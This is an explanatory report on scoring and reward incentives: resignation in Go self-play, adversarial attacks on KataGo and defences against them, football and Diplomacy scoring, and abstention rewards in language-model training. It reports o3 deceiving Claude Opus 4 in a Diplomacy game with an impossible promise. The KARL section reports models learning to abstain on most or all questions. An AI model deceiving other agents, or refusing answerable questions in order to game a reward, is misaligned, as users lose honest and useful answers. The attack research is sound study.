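Suppose 100 of the program's 1,000 games are check games. In 80 of those 100, a player's rating falls below the threshold, and in 4 of those 80, that player recovers and wins. The rate is 4/80 = 5%, so the threshold has to come down slightly. The definition could also mean the share of all check games, which is 4/100 = 4% and within the limit. Since every game has one winner, 4% is also the share of winners who would have resigned, which is what statisticians usually mean by a false positive rate.

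At the same rates, the other 900 games would include 720 resignations, 36 of them wrong. The training data would list the wrong winner for those 36 games.

A hundred check games give only a rough estimate. If a player would have resigned in 80 of them, and 4 of those resignations would have been errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 12%. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of training, about 2,500 of them check games. If a player would have resigned in 2,000 of those, a measured rate of 5% would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

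The check can also miss mistaken resignations, because AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of the check games. If it can't win from a certain kind of winnable position, it will lose the check games too, and the resignations will look correct.

### Results that rest on an estimate

After a resignation, every position in the game enters the training data as a loss for the player who resigned, and the network learns to predict that result. Pardo and colleagues proposed a different remedy for interrupted episodes, in which the algorithm keeps its estimate of what would have followed. Resignation instead rounds an estimate of, for example, −0.92 down to −1. The rounding hardly matters if the estimate is right, but if the player would have won, the recorded result is off by 2, the difference between a loss (−1) and a win (+1).

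Such errors can persist because resigned games enter the training data as losses. In a made-up example, a program resigns when it estimates its chance of winning at less than 5%. It estimates 3% for one rare kind of position, but would win 40% of these games if it played on. In 1,000 such games, it resigns 900, plays out 100 and wins 40. The training data therefore contain 40 wins in 1,000 games, or 4%. A network that learns this figure exactly will keep resigning, because 4% is still below the threshold.

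If a program plays out a tenth of the games, the winning rate in the data is a tenth of the true winning chance, so any true chance below 50% stays under the 5% threshold. The overall check might not reveal the problem, because if these positions make up 1% of all resignations, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the rate of wrong resignations. Search could still break the loop by finding a winning line and raising the estimate before the program resigns. A trainer could also estimate the value of these positions from the check games alone.

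Resignation also removes endings from the data. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports difficulty training networks like AlphaZero's to predict results from the games of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's method. The paper suggests that Leela Zero may have resigned long before the endgame, in positions that are hard to judge. Small networks that failed on these games learned to predict results from the self-play games of ELF OpenGo, another reimplementation. But ELF was also the weaker program, and the positions in its games were easier to evaluate, so the comparison doesn't show how much resigning mattered.

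A program can end a game early without relying on an estimate of its chance of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's self-play settings end a game once every point on the board provably belongs to one side. A group of stones meets this standard, called *pass-alive*, if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. The result is then certain, but the game lasts much longer than if the program resigned at a 5% chance of winning.

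KataGo did resign in some test matches. In his comparison with ELF and Leela Zero, Wu ended games when a player's estimated chance of winning fell below 2%. A wrong resignation there gives one game in the comparison the wrong result, but it doesn't train the network on a false result.

### Who counts the points

Under *area scoring*, a player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection those stones surround. Players usually stop before capturing every stone that is bound to die. They agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count what remains.

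A program training against itself can't discuss the score with an opponent, so AlphaGo Zero used *Tromp-Taylor* rules in training, a form of area scoring for computers. In their basic form, these rules treat every stone on the board as alive, and an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Silver and colleagues chose them because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. They used Chinese rules for tournament and test games.

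The two methods can lead to different winners. Suppose Black has a secure corner of 90 points, with 50 stones and 40 empty points. White has 70 stones across the rest of the board, where Black also has 20 stones that White could easily capture. White receives a komi of 6.5 points, and every empty region outside the corner touches stones of both colours.

| Source of points | After the players remove dead stones | Basic Tromp-Taylor count |
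|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 90 | 90 |
| Black's 20 stray stones | 0 | 20 |
| White's stones | 70 | 70 |
| Points White surrounds | 201 | 0 |
| Komi for White | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Result | White wins by 187.5 | Black wins by 33.5 |

White can win under either method by capturing the stray stones before passing. If White passes without capturing them, Black can pass too, and the computer counts the board with those stones still on it.

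### An opponent that wins by passing

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that does this to KataGo. Their method was like AlphaZero's, except that the opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the numbers inside it. It first played an older version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Training the opponent took about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

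The attacker takes a corner and scatters weak stones through the rest of the board. KataGo passes before capturing them, and the attacker passes in reply to end the game and wins on points. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with KataGo choosing its moves without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players.

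In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. It was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points. The attacker's network estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they look nothing like the games it had played against itself.

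Even very simple opponents could exploit the weakness. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every test game to a program that played random legal moves. The strongest network lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played random moves near the edge of the board.

The attack worked poorly once KataGo searched. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of its games to the attacker and 88% to a slower version that ran KataGo's search to predict each reply. With 16 visits, KataGo lost only 8% to the slower version, and with 32 or more, the attack failed. Search probably helps because it only has to examine KataGo's pass followed by the attacker's pass to reach the end of the game and count the points.

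### Is it a trick with the rules?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. A commenter in the forum thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* argued that the attack abuses technicalities in the computer rules and that KataGo would win under the rules people use. They later added that the matter was less clear-cut. The researchers concede on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo's confidence is right in a way, since it could easily capture most of the attacker's stones in its area.

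Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo played under rules it had trained on. Its training covered several rule sets, with the current one given to the network as input, and none was more common than the one in these tests. That rule set is a modified version of Tromp-Taylor that removes stones inside provably safe territory. The removal didn't help because KataGo passed before its territory was safe enough to qualify.

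On Reddit, KellinPelrine, a Go expert who later co-authored the paper, asked whether KataGo had really learned to capture dead stones. Its training could have included rules that give the same result as Tromp-Taylor only if both sides play out the captures, without ever requiring KataGo to play them out. The positions in which it passed suggest that it had not reliably learned to do so without search.

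One of the study's authors, a weak player, tried to copy the attack by hand. This failed against KataGo with the settings used in the study. It succeeded against a KataGo bot on a public server that had the "friendlyPassOk" setting on, which allows passes while dead stones are still on the board. The objection is a good one in the bot's case, because the setting relies on the opponent agreeing about which stones are dead, and the strict count did not allow for that agreement.

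In the main experiment, KataGo made a mistake under its own rules. Its reward counted these games as losses, so the stated objective already favoured capturing the stones before passing. But the mistake is weak evidence about KataGo's strength at Go as people play it, because human opponents would have conceded that it was winning. The attacker is a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the authors, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points in two games recorded in *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website.

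### Taking away the pass

To test whether passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues allowed KataGo to pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own provably safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. The restriction weakened KataGo slightly. The restricted version won about 46% of its games against the original, with and without search, a deficit of about 30 Elo points.

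The restriction also created a new weakness. In some positions, called *seki*, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. In one example, KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The restricted version has to move, loses its stones in the seki and loses the game by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker that regularly set up such positions. It beat the restricted KataGo but lost to the original, which could pass.

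The restriction is also a drawback for human opponents, because KataGo keeps playing long after the result is clear. Like blacklisting the Start button in Tetris, it removes the action that ended play badly without making the program better at judging when to use it. It also forces the program to play a move in positions where passing is correct.

### An attack that captures stones

Wang and colleagues answered the objection about rules by training a new attacker against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. People would call this a win under any ordinary rules, because the captured stones are removed before scoring.

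This *cyclic attack* also works when KataGo searches. It won 95.7% of games against the restricted KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any person above about 128 visits. The attacker also won 18 of 25 games (72%) against the unrestricted KataGo using ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

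For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. A resignation threshold would not help KataGo, because it would resign only after the game was already lost. A program that stopped games when one side seemed certain to win would record these games as wins for KataGo.

The same attacker, without further training, beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, with resignation turned off. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Kellin Pelrine learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, beat several programs, including a version of KataGo with 100,000 visits.

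This weakness comes from an error in the network's estimate. KataGo's reward already correctly penalizes losing the ring, because a player who loses it usually loses the game. Self-play did little to correct the estimate because neither side could exploit the error. Rewriting the rules for passing or counting would therefore not remove the weakness.

### Defences and new attacks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to make Go programs resist these attacks. KataGo's developer had already begun using the simplest one, which was to start some self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of self-play from December 2022, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

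After further training, the attack worked again. A new version beat KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 in 65% of games with 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training, but another version of the attack, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against a May 2024 network that used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring. It uses the *superko* rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the capture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones would have gained nothing even without superko, so unfamiliarity with the rule doesn't explain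 the mistake.

For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had trained against. The last attacker, trained against the final version of KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

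The remaining defence used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, used a local method to evaluate the safety of groups, and that this method failed on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker.

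| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last of the nine attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
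| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the defender's computing to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it almost never won at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo that searched more. But none of the defended programs was as dependable as a person, since people can tell even novices how to avoid the ring.

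Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computing. It is harder to produce enough different attacks to train on. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The new rings look to a person like small variations on the old one, but KataGo's defence against one ring did not carry over reliably to the next.

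Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using DeepNash's method from Stratego, which aims for a policy that no opponent can exploit. They did not test either in Go.

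## Scoring rules across a tournament in football and Diplomacy

A chess engine or Go program can treat each game separately. The organisers of a league or cup add results together, so they also have to decide how many points a draw earns and how to separate teams that finish level. These decisions can give a team a reason to do something that would make no sense in a single game.

### Barbados against Grenada

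In January 1994, Barbados and Grenada met in a qualifying group for football's Caribbean Cup. The third team, Puerto Rico, had beaten Barbados 1–0 and lost 2–0 to Grenada. Only one team could qualify. If Barbados won, each team would have one win and one defeat, so goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) would decide the group.

The organisers did not allow draws. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams played extra time until one of them scored, and that goal counted double. Grenada had beaten Puerto Rico 2–0 with a single goal in extra time.

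| Result | Barbados's goal difference | Grenada's goal difference | Team that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados wins by 1 in normal time | 0 | +1 | Grenada |
| Barbados wins by 2 in normal time | +1 | 0 | Barbados |
| Barbados wins in extra time | +1 | 0 | Barbados |
| Grenada wins | −2 or worse | +3 or better | Grenada |

Barbados led 2–0, which was enough to advance, until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados tried for a third goal until the 87th minute, when its players stopped attacking and the defender Sealy deliberately kicked the ball into his own net to make the score 2–2.

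By a rough estimate, the own goal gave Barbados a better chance of qualifying than attacking for another goal would have. A team that averages 1.5 goals per match has about a 5% chance of scoring in any given three minutes, and all-out attack might raise that to 10% or 15%. After the own goal, Barbados had to keep the score level for three minutes and then score first in extra time. If it had an 80% chance of doing the first and an even chance of doing the second, its chance of qualifying was 40%. Waiting until late in the match also made sense, because an earlier own goal would have given Grenada longer to respond.

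Grenada could now qualify by scoring in either net. A goal against Barbados would win the match 3–2, and an own goal would lose it by only one, which was still enough to qualify. Both were much better than extra time, so Grenada's best plan was to attack whichever net had fewer defenders. According to the match report on the fact-checking site Snopes, Grenada's players realised this too late. Sealy had expected it and went to stand beside Grenada's goalkeeper. Barbados protected both nets until the 90 minutes were up, and Thorne scored the winner four minutes into extra time, making the official score 4–2.

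Grenada's coach, James Clarkson, said he felt cheated and called whoever wrote the rules "a candidate for a madhouse". FIFA did not punish Barbados, which had broken no rule. The organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament.

Counting an extra-time goal double is harmless within one match, because a team that wins 4–2 gets the same three points as one that wins 3–2. It causes trouble only when the organisers add up goals across matches. If the goal had counted once, Barbados would have won by one in extra time and been eliminated, so the own goal would have been pointless. Dropping goal difference would have been harder, because each team would have beaten one of the others and head-to-head results could not have ranked them.

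### From two points to three

The Football League in England raised the reward for a win from two points to three in 1981, and FIFA extended the change to leagues around the world in 1995. A draw still earned one point and a defeat none. The change was meant to encourage attacking play. It lowered the draw value from ½ to ⅓ of a win, so a level team should take more risks to win.

A team's incentives depend on whether it is ahead or behind. The next table shows how many points a goal is worth in each situation if nobody scores again.

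| Event | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| A level team takes the lead | +1 | +2 |
| A trailing team equalises | +1 | +1 |
| A leading team concedes an equaliser | −1 | −2 |
| A level team falls behind | −1 | −1 |

The rule doubles both the points gained by breaking a tie and the points lost by giving up a lead. Level teams therefore have more reason to attack, and leading teams have more reason to defend, whether legally or by fouling. The rule can also make teams more defensive when the score is level. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2009), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, describe a model by Brocas and Carrillo in which weaker teams start a match more cautiously under the new rule to avoid falling behind early. They then try to break the tie near the end, when the opponent has little time to reply.

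### More shots and more fouls

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied the rule change in Spain. To separate its effect from any general change in how teams played, they compared league matches before and after the rule change, then subtracted the change in the same teams' play in a competition whose rewards had stayed the same.

Palacios-Huerta summarises the results in a later survey. Teams took more shots and won more corners, as FIFA had hoped, but they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards, the referee's formal warning. The number of goals did not change. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer shots when they were ahead. The new rule reduced attendance, because teams that played dirtier drew smaller crowds at away matches.

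Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared the 1994/95 season with 1998/99 so that teams would have had time to adapt. Del Corral and colleagues object that in 1998/99 referees also began sending players off for tackles from behind, so two rule changes could have affected the result. Del Corral and colleagues therefore compared 1994/95 with 1995/96, and counted red cards, which remove a player for the rest of the match.

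| Score when the player was sent off | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| His team was losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The match was level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| His team was winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The red-card rate for winning teams nearly doubled, while the rate for losing teams fell. After adjusting for the teams, the referee, the time played and other factors, del Corral and colleagues found no significant change in the overall chance of a red card, because the two changes cancelled out. This pattern fits the table of incentives well, since the leading team has more to lose under the new rule. The numbers are small, though, with winning teams receiving about 27 red cards in the first season's 380 matches and about 60 in the second season's 462. The study also doesn't compare the results with a competition that kept the old rule,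 so it can't rule out some other difference between the two seasons.

### Did draws become rarer?

Studies disagree about how the rule affected draws and goals. *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010), the most favourable, covers 35 countries over 30 years and finds that the rule increased goals and reduced the share of draws. Shepotylo (2010), in *The law of unintended consequences in soccer*, also finds fewer draws in European leagues between 1990 and 1997, but no more goals. He attributes the lack of extra goals to leading teams defending more, which offset the extra attacking in level matches. The fall in draws came largely from teams that had often played for a draw away from home.

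Two studies of the German league reach different conclusions about the three-point rule. Dilger and Geyer, in *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?*, compare league matches with cup matches, which the rule did not affect. They find evidence of fewer draws, more narrow wins and more defensive play by leading teams. Lee and Parinduri, in *Does the three-point rule make soccer more exciting?* (2016), look for a sudden change when the rule came in. They find no evidence of more goals or more decisive matches, only some evidence that teams losing at half-time scored more in the second half.

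The two methods may measure different things. A search for a sudden change would miss an effect that built up gradually or began early. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* reports a slight fall in draws that started two seasons before the rule took effect. The paper interprets this as a sign that teams anticipated the change, but the fall may also be part of an older trend.

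*Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives* (Haugen and Heen, 2018) reports that in England, where the rule began, 27% of top-division matches ended in a draw both from 1946 to 1981 and afterwards. It also reports that English teams became much less equal from the mid-1970s, which should have made draws rarer even without a new rule. The better-controlled evidence therefore suggests that the rule changed how teams played and perhaps made draws a little rarer. There is weaker evidence that it made football more attractive, which was the aim. The rule rewards winning rather than attacking, and a team can also protect a lead by fouling.

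### Trading wins

The three-point rule also creates a reason to cooperate. Two teams in a league usually meet twice a season, once at each ground. Two draws earn each team 2 points, but if each wins its home match, they get 3 points each. Under the old rule, both outcomes earned each team 2 points, so teams gained nothing by agreeing to trade wins.

The gain from trading is smaller if the alternative is honest play instead of two certain draws. Suppose the teams are equally good and draw with probability d. Each then wins with probability (1 − d)/2, so its expected total from two honest matches is

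2 × [3(1 − d)/2 + d] = 3 − d.

An agreement to trade wins guarantees each team 3 points over the two matches, a gain of d points, where d is the probability of a draw. At the English draw rate of 27%, each team gains 0.27 points. If a win is worth W, a draw D and a loss 0, the gain is d(W − 2D), which is zero when a draw is worth half a win. This is the constant-sum condition from the start of the report, applied to two matches.

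Haugen and Heen point out that the incentive is strongest between equal teams. If 27% of matches are drawn, the better team prefers honest play once it wins more than 41% of matches and its opponent wins fewer than 32%, so even a modest difference in strength removes the incentive. The agreement is also hard to enforce, because the team that gets its win first would do better to break its promise in the second match. Haugen and Heen acknowledge that their model ignores the order of the matches.

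Haugen and Heen looked for signs of agreements to trade wins in 25 European leagues. If teams play honestly, leagues with more evenly matched teams should have more draws, but this pattern should weaken or disappear if equal teams trade wins. They found almost no relation between balance and draws, which they call consistent with collusion but not proof of it.

The estimated slope was 0.044 with a standard error of about 0.10, so the true slope could plausibly be as high as 0.26. At that slope, the most balanced league in the sample would have nearly 8 percentage points more draws than the least balanced one. The data therefore can't distinguish a league in which teams trade many wins from one in which equal teams honestly draw more often. *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer* (Shepotylo, 2010) also argues on theoretical grounds that a long season gives teams opportunities to trade points.

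Ice hockey offers a similar case. From the 1999/2000 season, the National Hockey League in North America gave one point to a team that lost in overtime, while the winner still got two. A match decided in overtime was then worth three points in total, compared with two for a match decided in normal time, so teams that were level near the end of normal time had a shared interest in reaching overtime. Del Corral and colleagues cite a study by Abrevaya, which found that fewer matches ended tied but more went to overtime.

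Haugen and Heen describe a system in Norwegian hockey that avoids this. A win in normal time earns 3 points and a loss 0, while a win in overtime earns 2 and a loss 1, so every match is worth 3 points in total. Two equal teams that reach overtime can expect 1.5 points each, half of what a normal-time win earns.

Even a fixed total of points doesn't prevent cooperation if points are only a means to something else. At the 1982 World Cup, when a win was worth two points, West Germany and Austria played out a 1–0 German win that sent both through and eliminated Algeria. The match awarded the same total number of points as any other, but the number of places in the next round that the two teams could take between them wasn't fixed, because one could come at Algeria's expense.

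### Dividing a draw in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has third parties in every game. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. The map has 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Reaching 18 is often difficult because the others can unite against whoever is ahead, so the surviving players may agree to a draw.

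Tournament organisers must decide what such a draw is worth to each survivor. One common rule, *draw-size scoring*, gives the survivors equal shares of one point. Another, *sum-of-squares scoring*, divides the point in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Suppose three players are left, with 17, 10 and 7 centres. The squares are 289, 100 and 49, which sum to 438, so the leader gets 289/438, or about 0.66. The table also shows a simpler division in proportion to the number of centres.

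| Centres | Equal shares | Proportional to squares | Proportional to centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The leader is one centre short of winning. Suppose that a leader who plays on wins outright with probability p and otherwise scores 0 because another player wins. The leader should then refuse the draw when p is above 33% under equal shares, but only when it is above 66% under squares. The squares rule already rewards the leader for reaching 17 centres, so it gives them less reason to play on for the eighteenth.

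A failed attempt to win doesn't always end in defeat. If it leaves the leader with an expected score of f, and the draw on offer is worth s, refusing is right when

p > (s − f)/(1 − f).

If the attempt fails but the same three players still draw, f is ⅓ under equal shares, so the leader should refuse the draw if it has any chance of winning. Under squares, losing centres in the attempt can reduce the leader's score. If it would then draw with 12 centres against 12 and 10, f is 0.37, and the leader should refuse only when p is above 46%. Equal shares therefore encourage a leader who is safe from elimination to keep playing for a win.

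The rules also change who has reason to attack whom. Under equal shares, the two larger players can raise their scores from ⅓ to ½ by eliminating the smallest. Under squares, the second player would still gain from this. If it took all seven of the smallest player's centres, both survivors would have 17 and score ½, up from 0.23 for the second player but down from 0.66 for the leader. The leader should therefore protect the smallest player, because the leader's share is larger when the other centres are spread among more opponents. A leader with 17 centres facing six opponents, five with 3 centres and one with 2, would score 0.86.

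Both rules always distribute exactly one point, so the game is constant-sum. Two players in such a game would have nothing to gain from cooperating, but with three or more, any two can gain at the expense of another, and alliances are central to play. The guarantees for self-play in two-player constant-sum games also do not hold with more players.

Adding scores across rounds can change the value of a draw again. Suppose a player enters the last round 0.5 points behind, cares only about finishing first, and knows that the leader has been eliminated from another game and will score nothing more. With 17 centres against 10 and 7, a draw under equal shares adds 0.33. That leaves the player behind, which is no better than a defeat, so the player should refuse the draw if there is any chance of an outright win. Under squares, the draw adds 0.66 and wins the tournament, so the player should accept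 it immediately.

### What the Diplomacy programs were playing for

DipNet, a 2019 program that played Diplomacy without negotiation, learned partly from the average of two rewards. One added a point for each supply centre gained and subtracted a point for each one lost. The other, applied at the end of the game, gave 34 points to an outright winner or, in a draw, divided them in proportion to the centres each player held.

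The points for centres do not cancel at the end of the game, even though they look like a learning aid. Without discounting, they add up to the final number of centres minus the starting number, like the leftover material bonus in the chess example. If we leave out the starting number, which the player can't change, a leader with 17 centres gets (17 + 17)/2 = 17 for a draw, (18 + 34)/2 = 26 for an outright win with 18 centres, and 0 for elimination. The leader should therefore refuse a draw only when its chance of winning is above 17/26, or about 65%, compared with 50% under the final reward alone. By coincidence, the points for centres bring DipNet's reward close to the squares rule in this position.

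Meta's later programs used the squares rule itself. SearchBot (2020) also played without negotiation, while Cicero (2022) negotiated with people in English. In 40 online games against people, Cicero averaged 25.8%, about twice its opponents' average score. This average includes fractions of a point from games without an outright winner, so it is not the share of games Cicero won. Equal shares would have given a different average for the same final positions, and training a program under that rule would have rewarded different positions.

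Language models have also played Diplomacy under a rule that excludes draws, in games that the media company Every organised in 2025. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to victory when OpenAI's o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules made impossible. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Claude had given up an alliance for a result that had no value under the scoring, though one game is little evidence of how these models usually play.

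## Partial credit and permission to give up in language model training and tests

A language model answering a factual question can be right, be wrong, or say that it doesn't know, much as a chess player can win, lose or draw. Whoever scores the answers has to decide how many points "I don't know" should get. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models with students who guess in exams. It doesn't mention draws, but the calculation is the same as for a player who can take a certain draw or gamble on a win.

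### When "I don't know" scores nothing

Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Abstention*, a model's choice to say it doesn't know or to stop without submitting an answer, then scores the same as a mistake. The draw value is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. A random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

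Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose a penalty for mistakes. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −k, then answering with confidence p is worth

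p − k(1 − p),

which is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. (The paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) On the scale from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, abstaining is worth exactly k/(1 + k).

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. It then scores 70 points with no penalty, 40 if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and −20 if each loses 3. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it scores 60 under all three rules.

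Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. Otherwise, the size of the hidden penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. A model that knows the threshold can adjust to it. There is some evidence that models can do this, though not precisely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, since one extra point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

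### Training with a third reward

Kalai and colleagues' case rests on incentives, and *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such incentives by training small models with different rewards. For each question, the model writes several answers, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its responses are one or the other. Raising the reward for abstention to 0 makes the model more likely to abstain on such questions.

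The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG benchmark, with relevant documents supplied for each question. A right answer always earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining to answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if confidence exceeds | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
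| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Abstentions rose with their reward, as the arithmetic predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best and that +0.5 causes too much abstention. Their measure subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which puts an abstention halfway between the two. Moving from 0 to +0.5 raised abstentions by 9.7 percentage points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6. On net, about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right. At +0.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so withholding these answers looks like following the reward.

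Training with the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half for both Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, with or without documents to consult, mostly because the models abstained instead. Accuracy did not generally improve. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 37.7% before training to 44.4% after it with documents, but fell from 32.1% to 31.0% without them. Qwen became less accurate in both conditions.

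### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three-valued reward on NaturalQuestions, a collection of factual questions, and found much more abstention. Early in training, most of the mixed groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such groups, rewarding abstention more than a mistake pushes the model to abstain before it has learned to answer more questions correctly. In one run the model came to abstain on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning, like a model in *GameSmith* after a batch of draws.

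Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, penalizes abstaining as much as a mistake if at least one answer in the group is correct, and gives it a reward of +1 if none is. The first stage of training also uses an ordinary two-valued reward on half the data, to encourage the model to attempt answers.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
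| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-valued reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-valued reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |

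The last column is, in effect, the three-valued reward itself. The Llama model trained on that reward earned less of it than the KARL version did, so training did not find the best policy, and the fault lay partly in the learning. The run that ended with the model abstaining on every question is a clearer failure, because it scored 0 when a positive score was within reach, like the Tennis agents that stopped serving. But the Qwen model that abstained on 83% of questions earned more of the three-valued reward than its KARL counterpart. It does far worse on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which penalises heavy abstention. Whether 83% is too much therefore depends on how much users value an abstention.

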